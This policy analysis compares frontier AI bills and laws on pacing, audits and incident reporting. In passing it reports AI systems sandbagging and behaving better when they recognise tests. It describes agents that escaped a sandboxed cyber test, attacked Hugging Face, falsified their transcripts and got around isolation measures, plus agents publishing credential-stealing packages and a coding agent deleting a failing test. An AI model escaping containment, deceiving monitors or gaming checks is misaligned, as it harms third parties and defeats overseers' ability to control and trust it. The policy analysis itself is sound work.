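ControlAI also lists capabilities that no system may have, even below the thresholds. One rule is that AI systems "should not improve or develop other AI systems". Taken literally, this would prohibit an engineer at a small company from using a coding assistant to fix an error in a spam filter. The rule needs a test of how capable the resulting system is or how little human direction it received.

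After a year, the FRONTIER Act would bar large developers from developing, releasing or operating a frontier model unless they file a yearly disclosure statement and pay a fee. This requirement resembles a license, but the statement covers owners, addresses and contacts, not safety, and the clause gives the under secretary no ground for refusing it.

When a developer applies for a license to train a model, the regulator cannot test the model because it does not exist yet. The regulator has to judge the developer's plans and extrapolate from earlier models. But Anthropic's August report acknowledges that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. A training license should therefore expire at set points during the run, so that the regulator can examine intermediate versions before allowing training to continue.

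### Amodei's outline of November 30

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* lists principles for a federal law and is not a draft bill. It names five: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing.

Companies would have to assess a new frontier model before training it, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed private bodies would then test it for dangers in areas such as biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable, but it would have to follow a defined administrative process. The most detailed public summary comes from a hostile source, Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). It reports that under the fifth principle, CAISI or a similar agency would set capability thresholds and the safety and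 security measures required at each one, and would block models that exceeded a threshold without those measures. The agency would not have to show that the danger was imminent, whereas the industry draft that Anthropic backed in October would require it to do so.

The embedded evaluators would work inside the company with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that they would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished product.

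The newest idea is a speed limit. A developer would have to wait, initially 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait, and safety work would probably be exempt. The wait would give people time to study the model before it influenced its successor.

Anthropic has begun a 14-day version of this rule as an experiment and postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, adds that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models. These steps show that a company can survive some delay, but Anthropic can end them at any time.

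Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Some critics find the outline too weak. According to Common Dreams, Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that the waiting periods were "too fast" and that the industry could still get dangerously close to full self-improvement. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day promise inadequate and imagines six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and some critical level of capability.

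Over six model generations, 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, and waits of 60 to 90 days would add at most 360 to 540 days. The actual delay would be shorter, because a company can keep working with its previous model and prepare the next training run while it waits. A developer might avoid the rule by improving its models in steps too small to count as "significantly more capable", or by using unfinished versions of a model before training officially ends. To prevent this, a statute would have to measure improvement against the last model that completed the wait and cover unfinished versions.

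Hot Air argues against the outline on the grounds that people connected with Anthropic dominate AI evaluation, so the company's associates would end up inspecting its competitors. It also reports a complaint that sample legislation circulated by Anthropic defines frontier models as those above 10²⁵ operations, when frontier models use about 10²⁷. If that is accurate, duties meant for a handful of leading companies could apply to much smaller ones. Strict conflict-of-interest rules and a higher threshold would meet both objections without abandoning the outline.

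Hot Air's point that the law would bind only American companies is harder to answer. The site cites one index on which a Chinese model from November scored just 0.6 points below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Amodei would respond by tightening export controls and cutting off China's remote access to data centers, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A longer mandatory wait depends more on these measures working.

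Twelve days before the outline appeared, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knew what pacing meant or how it would work. The waiting period is a concrete answer, but Amodei leaves the thresholds to an agency, which would decide what capabilities are too dangerous and what safeguards are good enough.

The table compares the provisions on who decides and what a failed test would do.

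| Text | Who sets the pass mark | Does a failed test bar release? | Are training and internal use covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | Developer | Only if its framework promises this | Internal use, but no check before training |
| FRONTIER Act, sections 3(b) and 4 | Developer, subject to federal minimum requirements | Only if its framework promises this | Internal use, but no safety check before training |
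| EU AI Act with Code of Practice | Developer, using state-of-the-art methods and subject to challenge by the AI Office | Yes, for companies that sign the code | Both, for models meant for the European market |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Developer, which must justify the remaining risk | No | Government evaluation is tied to release |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Nobody, until Congress adopts a permanent system | No, but refusing to take part does | No |
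| ControlAI's proposal | Regulator | Yes | Both |
| Amodei's outline | Government agency | Yes, if the agency blocks the model | Both |

### What tests can establish

All of these rules rely on tests to some degree, and tests are better at finding danger than at ruling it out. A model that fails to write a working cyberattack in a test may still be able to write one, because the evaluators may have prompted it badly, given it too little time or lacked a software tool that a criminal will later think of. The model might also have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

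Models can often tell when someone is testing them. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling the two sources apart, and people scored 0.92, on a standard measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. More recent models may well do better.

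The ability to recognize tests affects how models behave. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as hiding mistakes or secretly breaking rules. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent across their tests. But they also found that models misbehaved less when they recognized a test, so some of that improvement may not carry over to real use. As of August 2026, Anthropic still listed the possibility that such awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe" as a limitation of its own risk assessment.

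Evaluators are much more likely to miss sabotage if a model can recognize tests. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model sabotages 2 percent of tasks when it believes they are real and none when it recognizes a test. If it never recognizes tests, evaluators who run 500 of them have about a 1 in 24,000 chance of seeing no sabotage. If it recognizes 90 percent of tests, the sabotage rate they observe drops to 0.2 percent, and their chance of seeing none rises to 37 percent.

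0.98⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, but 0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Westover and Sheffield's doubts about approving models one by one are therefore well founded when approval depends on a model behaving well in tests. They apply less to a rule that blocks a model after a bad result, because evaluators who have seen a model design a weapon don't need to know whether it recognized the test. Legislators could automatically bar the release of a model that fails a test and permit only a limited release of one that passes, widening access only as evidence from real use comes in.

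## Who checks what the developer says?

Developers run most safety tests on their own models and decide how to describe the results. An outsider can check whether the company followed its safety framework, or judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough.

A company's framework might promise to give every new model a 60-question biology test and to withhold any model that scores above 80 percent. If its latest model scores 74 percent and the company releases it, a compliance auditor will find nothing wrong. Someone judging whether the framework is adequate would ask whether the 60 questions cover what a weapons maker needs to know, and why the limit is 80 percent. But if a rival has an excellent test and skips it because a launch is running late, a compliance audit should reveal that.

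The July text of the FRONTIER Act leaves compliance to the yearly auditor and adequacy to the independent verification organization (IVO).

### The yearly compliance audit

Under section 4(c), a large developer would have to hire its first auditor within a year of the bill's enactment or 90 days of first qualifying as large, whichever is later. The auditor would have access to records, staff and computer systems. The developer could restrict copying and note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises.

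The auditor would report whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its framework, explain any material deviation and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether it had empowered the managers responsible. The developer would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The bill sets no deadline for the audit, and the 30 days begin only when the report arrives. A slow audit could describe models that customers no longer use. The redaction rules also conflict, because section 4(c) gives the under secretary a redacted copy while section 4(f) requires an unredacted one. The sponsors should choose the unredacted copy.

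### How the verifier scheme would work

To become an IVO, an organization would submit a plan to the under secretary describing its tests and metrics, its procedure for prescribing corrections, how it would keep its methods current, and the qualifications of its staff. Before granting a license, the under secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate to "ensure" acceptable mitigation under the bill's cost-benefit test. Because a clean test result proves so little, an official who took "ensure" literally might never license anyone. A realistic standard would require that the plan be likely to detect inadequate mitigation.

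Very large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year after the under secretary first licenses one that can take on a client. If the bill became law on April 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due by September 28. If the first such license followed in January 2028, developers would have until January 2029 to hire an IVO, and the first report might not arrive until July 2029.

The developer would have to give its IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems on request. The developer could impose only narrowly tailored security rules, and the IVO would describe any material limit on its access in its report.

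The IVO would decide how often to report, but at least once every six months, and would send each report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time. If a report arrived on March 1, the developer would have until March 15 to tell the IVO in writing what it had done, or intended to do, about the recommended corrections. The IVO would then have seven days, until March 22, to give its opinion on whether those actions were adequate. By March 31, the developer would send the under secretary a response containing that opinion and publish a redacted copy of the original report.

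If an IVO determined between reports that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, perhaps because the model had shown an unexpected capability, it would have seven days to submit a supplemental report. If it determined that inadequate mitigation posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could consider an emergency order.

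A problem that is serious but not imminent gets a weaker response. The developer might reply on March 15 that it will fix a faulty safeguard next year, and the IVO might call that inadequate. Section 5 would require the developer to submit its reply and publish the report, but would not expressly require it to fix the safeguard. The under secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", which may be meant to fill this gap, though the phrase could refer to corrections by the IVO itself. Congress should require a developer to fix such a problem or persuade the under secretary that the fix is unnecessary.

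### Losing a license, and immunity from suit

The under secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if the IVO seriously departed from its plan, lost its independence or breached its duties under section 5. The same would apply if the plan was materially misleading or the IVO's methods became obsolete.

An IVO could also lose its license for verifying a model that turned out to lack acceptable mitigation. It could keep the license by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and that the developer's failure to make the correction was to blame. This gives an IVO a strong reason to record the problems it finds. A nervous IVO might list every conceivable weakness, leaving officials to work out which ones matter.

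Under the bill, however, a licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. An IVO that acted consistently with section 5 and the under secretary's rules could not be guilty of willful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from the federal law that shields makers of vaccines and drugs used in public health emergencies.

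Without some protection, few firms would want the work. A company with 60 employees can't pay for a $5 billion disaster, and an insurer would have no record of past losses to use in setting a premium. But this immunity is broader than that argument justifies. If an IVO knowingly signed a false report and the model then destroyed $5 billion of property without injuring anyone, the owners could not sue the IVO. Section 5 forbids an IVO from knowingly misrepresenting facts, but its fines apply only to developers, so the IVO would mainly risk losing its license.

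Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, favor a narrower protection for auditors who work in good faith and follow established best practices. They also want lawmakers to avoid leaving a gap in liability. Congress could come close to this by letting victims sue over knowing misrepresentation, including for property damage, and by capping what an IVO pays for an honest mistake.

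### Illinois: yearly audits from 2028

Illinois's SB 315 is the first American law to require third-party audits for large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audit requirement begins on January 1, 2028, for companies with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have no equivalent requirement.

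Much of the wording of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, matches section 4(c) of the FRONTIER Act almost exactly. The Illinois audit is somewhat broader because it covers every duty in the same section. An auditor would therefore check whether the company had followed its framework, and also whether it had published its release reports and sent the state its summaries of internal-use risk, but nobody would judge whether the framework was any good. Like the federal bill, the Illinois text sets no deadline for finishing the audit, and it entitles state officials only to a redacted copy.

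A developer could meet Illinois's requirements by complying with a federal law that the state has designated as a substitute. That law would have to require equivalent or stricter audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting. Illinois's own audits cover incident reporting only indirectly, through the framework, so the state's emergency management agency would have to decide what "equivalent" means before designating a federal law.

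### California: rules for auditors, but no required audit

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. Neither makes a frontier developer undergo an audit.

SB 813 began as a much bolder bill, as the successive versions preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. In the first version, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified model later injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had exercised reasonable care unless the injured person rebutted that presumption. Companies would have had equally strong reasons to seek certification and to look for a lenient certifier.

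By January 2026 the certifying bodies had become IVOs, overseen by a new state commission, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). The same document names the organization Fathom as the bill's source. In July the bill still distinguished audits of compliance with state law from assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The final version dropped both the commission and the advanced standard.

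The signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to write criteria for designating IVOs, which in California are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI. Unlike a federal IVO, a California IVO would have no power to make a developer open its records and no duty to refer dangers to anyone. In a lawsuit, an audit that followed one of the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. Any developer can decline to hire an IVO, including those that most need checking, though a careful company might hire one to reassure customers.

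AB 1405 regulates the auditors. Starting January 1, 2029, the signed text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars anyone who has not joined a public registry from selling or conducting audits of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors may not check their own work or have a financial or business interest that would impair their independence. They may not assign anyone to an audit who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. The law also protects employees from retaliation if they report an auditor's misconduct to the state.

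Legislators weakened one of the rules on auditor independence. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company until 12 months after they had audited it. The signed version bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job with the developer only while they are taking part in its audit, so an auditor could start work there the day after the audit ends. Licensed accountants are exempt from the independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards.

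Other states may adopt similar laws next year, MLex (2026) predicts.

| Text | What the outsider checks | Who must hire one | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, section 4(c) (bill) | Whether the developer followed its framework | Large developers, every year | Up to a year after enactment |
| FRONTIER Act, section 5 (bill) | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | Very large developers, with reports at least every six months | Up to a year after the first suitable IVO gets its license |
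| SB 315 (enacted) | Whether the developer followed its framework and met related duties | Developers with more than $500 million in revenue, every year | January 1, 2028 |
| SB 813 (enacted) | Risks of an AI system, if a company asks | Nobody | Criteria due by January 1, 2028 |
| AB 1405 (enacted) | Controls needed to comply with state law | Nobody, but auditors must register | January 1, 2029 |

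### What auditors can do now

Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments of AI use public information and products that anyone can try. When a developer grants deeper access, it usually negotiates an individual contract whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can then influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, which reflects the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, they see more confidential material, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the company. At level 4, they could rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline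 for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

The access rights in section 5 of the FRONTIER Act would probably allow a level 2 assessment. But the IVO's lead partner would have to certify that each report is accurate and omits no material information. Nobody working at level 2 can be sure of that, because the developer might have hidden something. The certification should cover only what the IVO knows after a reasonable search.

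Audit findings can also become misleading within days or weeks if the model or its surrounding software changes. Brundage and colleagues therefore want periodic reviews combined with automated monitoring and new checks after major releases or incidents. Illinois requires nothing between its yearly audits. The FRONTIER Act's seven-day supplemental reports are much closer to this proposal.

### Can a firm judge the company that pays it?

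Governments turn to private verifiers partly because they lack the staff. A private firm can hire specialists at market salaries and revise its tests without going through a rulemaking. Licensing a few verifiers would take fewer officials than examining every model directly. Several contributors to the auditing paper work for organizations that evaluate models, so they stand to gain from demand for audits, though they are frank about what auditors can't yet do.

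The most obvious objection is that the developer chooses and pays its examiner. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. The FRONTIER Act and SB 315 forbid compliance auditors and developers from having financial interests in each other, and ban fees that depend on the result. But a developer can still hire a more lenient auditor the next year. An auditor with four clients paying $5 million each would lose a quarter of its income if one left.

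The FRONTIER Act leaves the details for IVOs to regulations, which must ensure "adequate independence from the artificial intelligence industry", but that industry would supply most of the IVOs' income. California avoided this difficulty by stating that reasonable payment for an audit is not in itself a conflict, and the federal bill should do the same. Brundage and colleagues would go further. They propose standard contract terms to prevent companies from shopping for favorable auditors and cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditors and developers, and they call for alternatives to payment by the audited company. Congress could have the under secretary assign IVOs to developers and pay the IVOs from a levy on the industry.

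There may also be too few qualified firms. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (April 2025) described third-party AI audits as a recent development. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract specialized work while remaining responsible for it, and would require the Government Accountability Office to report to Congress every year on the market's capacity and independence. But the act's one-year deadline would apply to every very large developer once a single IVO had room for one client, even if other developers could not find an IVO to hire. The deadline should instead run from the date the under secretary finds that IVOs have enough capacity for all of these developers.

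An IVO also has little to gain from failing a client, and its mistakes may stay hidden for years because catastrophes are rare. The threat of losing its license helps only if somebody looks for those mistakes. The under secretary could order another assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. This is probably the bill's best safeguard against leniency, provided a different IVO carries it out. Brundage and colleagues recommend a permanent "auditor of auditors", modeled on the body that inspects the firms that audit listed American companies. Illinois provides for neither repeat assessments nor such a body.

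None of these safeguards will be in place by December 31, the White House task force's deadline for hiring outside safety auditors, so the first auditors will work under whatever terms the developers agree to.

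## Which incidents must be reported, and how quickly?

An auditor who comes once a year may learn of a serious failure months after it happened. Incident-reporting rules shorten that delay by requiring the developer to tell the government within days, or sometimes hours. As of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted such rules for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since adopted them.

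### What counts as an incident

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". The definition, which Counsel Stack reproduces, covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
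- a frontier model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior and shows a material increase in catastrophic risk

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that Illinois's SB 315 does too. If a foreign government stole a developer's model weights, the developer would generally not have to report the theft in any of the three states until someone was hurt.

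The July text of the FRONTIER Act keeps these four kinds of event but removes the injury condition from theft and loss of control.

The AI Kill Switch Act uses the term "covered incident". In the U.S. House of Representatives draft of July 13, this means any of the following, if it happens outside testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
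- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the act defines a serious incident as one that results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches.

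### What starts the clock

The code also defines "without undue delay" in days. A developer that has signed it must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and the other kinds of serious harm within fifteen. The deadline is longer for deaths than for cybersecurity breaches, presumably because a cyberattack may still be spreading.

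| Text | What counts | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Weight theft or loss of control that injures someone; catastrophic harm; some deception | Discovery of the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority for 24-hour reports | Exempt from public records law; anonymized yearly summary |
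| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as SB 53 | A determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | An office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority for 24-hour reports | Exempt from public records law; anonymized yearly summary |
| EU Article 55(1)(c) and Code of Practice (act in force; code voluntary) | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment; under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches | Under the code, awareness of the model's involvement | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Confidential; the EU may share reports with foreign regulators that have signed confidentiality agreements |
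| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Any unauthorized access to weights; any loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception | Facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | Under secretary of commerce for AI security; law enforcement for 24-hour reports | Only staff who need to know; state attorneys general may opt in |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Interference with shutdown; 10 deaths or $100 million in damage; concealment; unintended goals | Awareness of the incident | 15 days | Secretary of homeland security | Exempt from federal and state freedom of information laws |

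New York's 72-hour deadline came out of a dispute between Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature. Hochul had proposed California's 15-day rule, which applied only once an incident had definitely occurred. Legislators won the shorter deadline and the "reasonable belief" test, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

When the reporting period starts may matter more than how many days it lasts. Suppose a hospital complains on March 1, 2027, that an AI agent changed a patient's dose and made her ill. On March 4, the developer finds signs in its logs that its frontier model ignored instructions to stop, and on March 20 outside investigators confirm this. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the logs are probably enough for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so the report is due on March 7. California's 15 days run from "discovering"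 the incident. If that means March 4, the deadline is March 19, but a company could argue that it discovered the incident only when the investigators confirmed it, which would move the deadline to April 4.

The 24-hour rule has a gap in both states. It applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but theft of weights and loss of control don't count as critical safety incidents until they have injured someone. A developer that lost control of a model inside a chemical plant could know that an explosion was likely and still have no duty under this rule to report it, unless the model had also deceived the developer. The FRONTIER Act would close the gap by covering loss of control even when no one has been injured. Its 24-hour report would go to law enforcement, whereas the states also allow a report to a public safety agency, which might be more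 able to help the plant.

In California, a developer must report the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether it involved internal use, according to Counsel Stack. The developer may add information later but doesn't have to. The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary require more by regulation. The European code's approach is better because signatories must follow a brief first report with updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. This warns officials early without making engineers write a full account while they are still trying to contain the damage.

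Every text in the table restricts access to the reports, sensibly, because they may describe weaknesses that attackers could use. California's officials can pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and state agencies. LawAI notes that they cannot pass them to other developers, who may have the same weakness, and that it is arguable whether they can share them with other states. The public gets a yearly summary. California's first is due on January 1, 2027, and may contain little because of how SB 53 defines an incident.

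### Harm done, or behavior that could lead to harm

Drafters can define an incident by the harm it causes or by what the model does. Harm is easier to prove because a company and a regulator will seldom disagree about whether anyone died, though they may disagree about whether the model was responsible. But a harm-based definition excludes near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not.

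Reports of near misses are valuable because near misses usually outnumber accidents. Suppose, using invented figures, that developers lose control of a model 40 times a year and that one in 100 of these events injures somebody. A regulator that hears only about injuries will get its first report after two and a half years on average, when about 100 events have occurred. It might have learned what was going wrong from any of the other 99. Aviation safety authorities collect reports of near misses for this reason.

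Arnold and Llerena also argue that governments know much less than developers about what frontier models do, and that the law's reporting requirement is meant to narrow this gap. If developers must report only mass casualties or enormous losses, officials will receive reports of events they already know about from the news.

Behavioral definitions are vague. People can argue for a long time about whether a model "deceived" its developer, especially if the answer depends on what the model intended. The fourth category in SB 53 also requires the developer to decide that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Arnold and Llerena object that this is backward, because a report should provide the information needed to make that judgment.

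A behavioral definition can also be far too broad. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program is pursuing a goal its operator did not intend, which, read literally, makes this a covered incident under the AI Kill Switch Act. If a company's agents carried out 10 million tasks a day and one in 10,000 went wrong in this way, the company would have to send the secretary of homeland security 1,000 reports a day, and officials would have trouble finding a serious incident among them. The bill's examples, which include overriding safety restrictions and gaining access to the model's own weights, show that its sponsors had more serious behavior in mind, but the definition isn't limited to those examples.

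### The attack on Hugging Face under American law

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on a more powerful internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test and confined the agents to an environment without internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face without being told to, apparently to do better on the test. According to LawAI, there were roughly 1,200 agents, and 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on July 9, while the incident was under way. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged on July 21 that its agents were responsible.

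SB 53 was the only one of the American texts in force at the time. It covers any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not the model has been released. One of the models was unreleased, and LawAI notes that public data do not confirm whether it crossed that threshold. If it did not, SB 53 encourages but does not require the developer to report an incident involving it.

Even if both models crossed the threshold, three of the four categories don't fit the attack, which injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The remaining category is deception, whose elements Arnold and Llerena examined soon after the disclosures. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but it was unclear whether they had tried to hide this. The exclusion for evaluations probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to elicit deception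 or an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena thought a material increase in catastrophic risk would be the hardest element to establish, and concluded that the law arguably did not require a report.

Later evidence strengthens the case for reporting. According to LawAI, some agents falsified their own transcripts and got around measures meant to isolate them from one another. Falsifying a transcript looks much more like deception aimed at a developer's monitoring than anything publicly known in July. It is still uncertain whether the last element, an increase in risk, is met. Hundreds of agents attacking an outside company together seems relevant to the risk of a much larger attack, but SB 53 does not specify how much the risk must increase.

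New York's RAISE Act would lead to almost the same result because its definition is identical. The developer would need only a reasonable belief that each element was present, which would make the last element slightly easier to establish. The Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so its coverage of an internal model running in a data center elsewhere might also be disputed.

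Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would very probably have had to report. Agents that leave a closed environment and attack a third party are a fairly clear case of losing control, although the bill does not define that phrase. It would not matter that nobody was injured. OpenAI knew the essential facts by July 21 at the latest, so the report would have been due by July 24. An unreleased model counts if the company uses it "in interstate or foreign commerce", which would normally include a large company's internal research. The report must state whether the incident involved internal use. The internal model's training compute would still be uncertain.

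The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have required a report of the breach Hugging Face announced, because the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The draft is dated July 13, three days before the announcement, so public news of the breach cannot have shaped the wording. But the breach was well known by the time the sponsors introduced the bill on July 23.

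The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment that simulates real conditions and uses adversarial methods to find flaws. One could argue that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents had left it, and that breaking into another company was never part of the test. OpenAI could reply that its evaluation was "other structured testing", which the bill neither defines nor expressly limits to controlled environments. Courts often interpret a general phrase in light of the specific word before it, so a judge might still require a controlled environment.

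OpenAI might not have needed that argument, because the bill's coverage rules would probably have excluded both models. The internal model was not offered to customers, and GPT-5.6 Sol had no sales in 2025.

It makes sense to exclude some tests, because developers deliberately provoke dangerous behavior to learn about it and would do so less if every bad result became an official incident. The FRONTIER Act's exclusion is narrower, covering only deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit such behavior". If researchers test whether a model will lie to its supervisors and it does, neither bill requires a report. If they test its hacking ability and it falsifies its records, the FRONTIER Act could require a report, but the AI Kill Switch Act would not as long as the event counts as testing.

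The FRONTIER Act has no exclusion for loss of control, so it may cover slightly too much. If a laboratory built a fake exit inside a secure environment to see whether a model would use it, the bill could arguably treat the model's escape through it as an incident. Both bills would work better if they exempted tests only while the effects stayed on systems whose owners had agreed to take part, which would exempt the fake exit but not the attack on Hugging Face.

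### What European regulators heard

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the European Commission's AI Office, but LawAI's analysis shows that EU law did not clearly require it to. OpenAI's report is therefore weak evidence that the EU has the better law.

The EU's legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident for AI systems, meaning products set up for a particular use. When they added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, they reused it without adapting it. Of the four results the definition lists, only serious harm to property could plausibly describe the attack, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects. On a literal reading, an attack that damaged only software and data was not a serious incident.

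The Commission's guidelines avoid this result by including serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure". This wording is ambiguous, but LawAI argues that it covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, because the Commission's examples include self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. The Code of Practice supports this reading, because it lists cyber offense among the risks that developers must address and requires a report if a model's involvement led "directly or indirectly" to a serious breach. The reading also fits the rule's purpose of keeping regulators informed, but neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court.

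It is also unclear whether the act covered the models at all, because it essentially applies to models on the European market. OpenAI never meant to release the internal model that did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol went on the market during the incident but before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems, and LawAI thinks Sol's involvement was the more natural trigger for a duty to report. If OpenAI had to report Sol's part in the attack, the "relevant information" would have included what the internal model did. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting the incident.

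If the code's five-day deadline applied and ran from July 21, OpenAI's first report was due by July 26.

OpenAI did not report an earlier incident to the AI Office. In May 2026, its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI suggests that uncertainty about the definition may partly explain why OpenAI did not report it, though this is an inference, and the company may have had other reasons.

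The breach of a government health portal in Australia's Medicare system happened in June but came to light only after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has not said whether it reported the breach to the AI Office. If OpenAI knew about it immediately and the code's deadline for cybersecurity breaches applied, it should have told the AI Office by July 5 at the latest, 11 days before Hugging Face's announcement. Read literally, however, the definition might not have required a report. The fundamental-rights category does not clearly cover the breach either, because Australian patients do not normally have rights under EU law. If agents had exposed patients' records at a hospital in Lyon, the incident might have been reportable as a breach of European data protection law.

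If officials had received reports in May and June, they could have asked OpenAI what it had changed before its next test. That might not have prevented the July attack, because the Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August.

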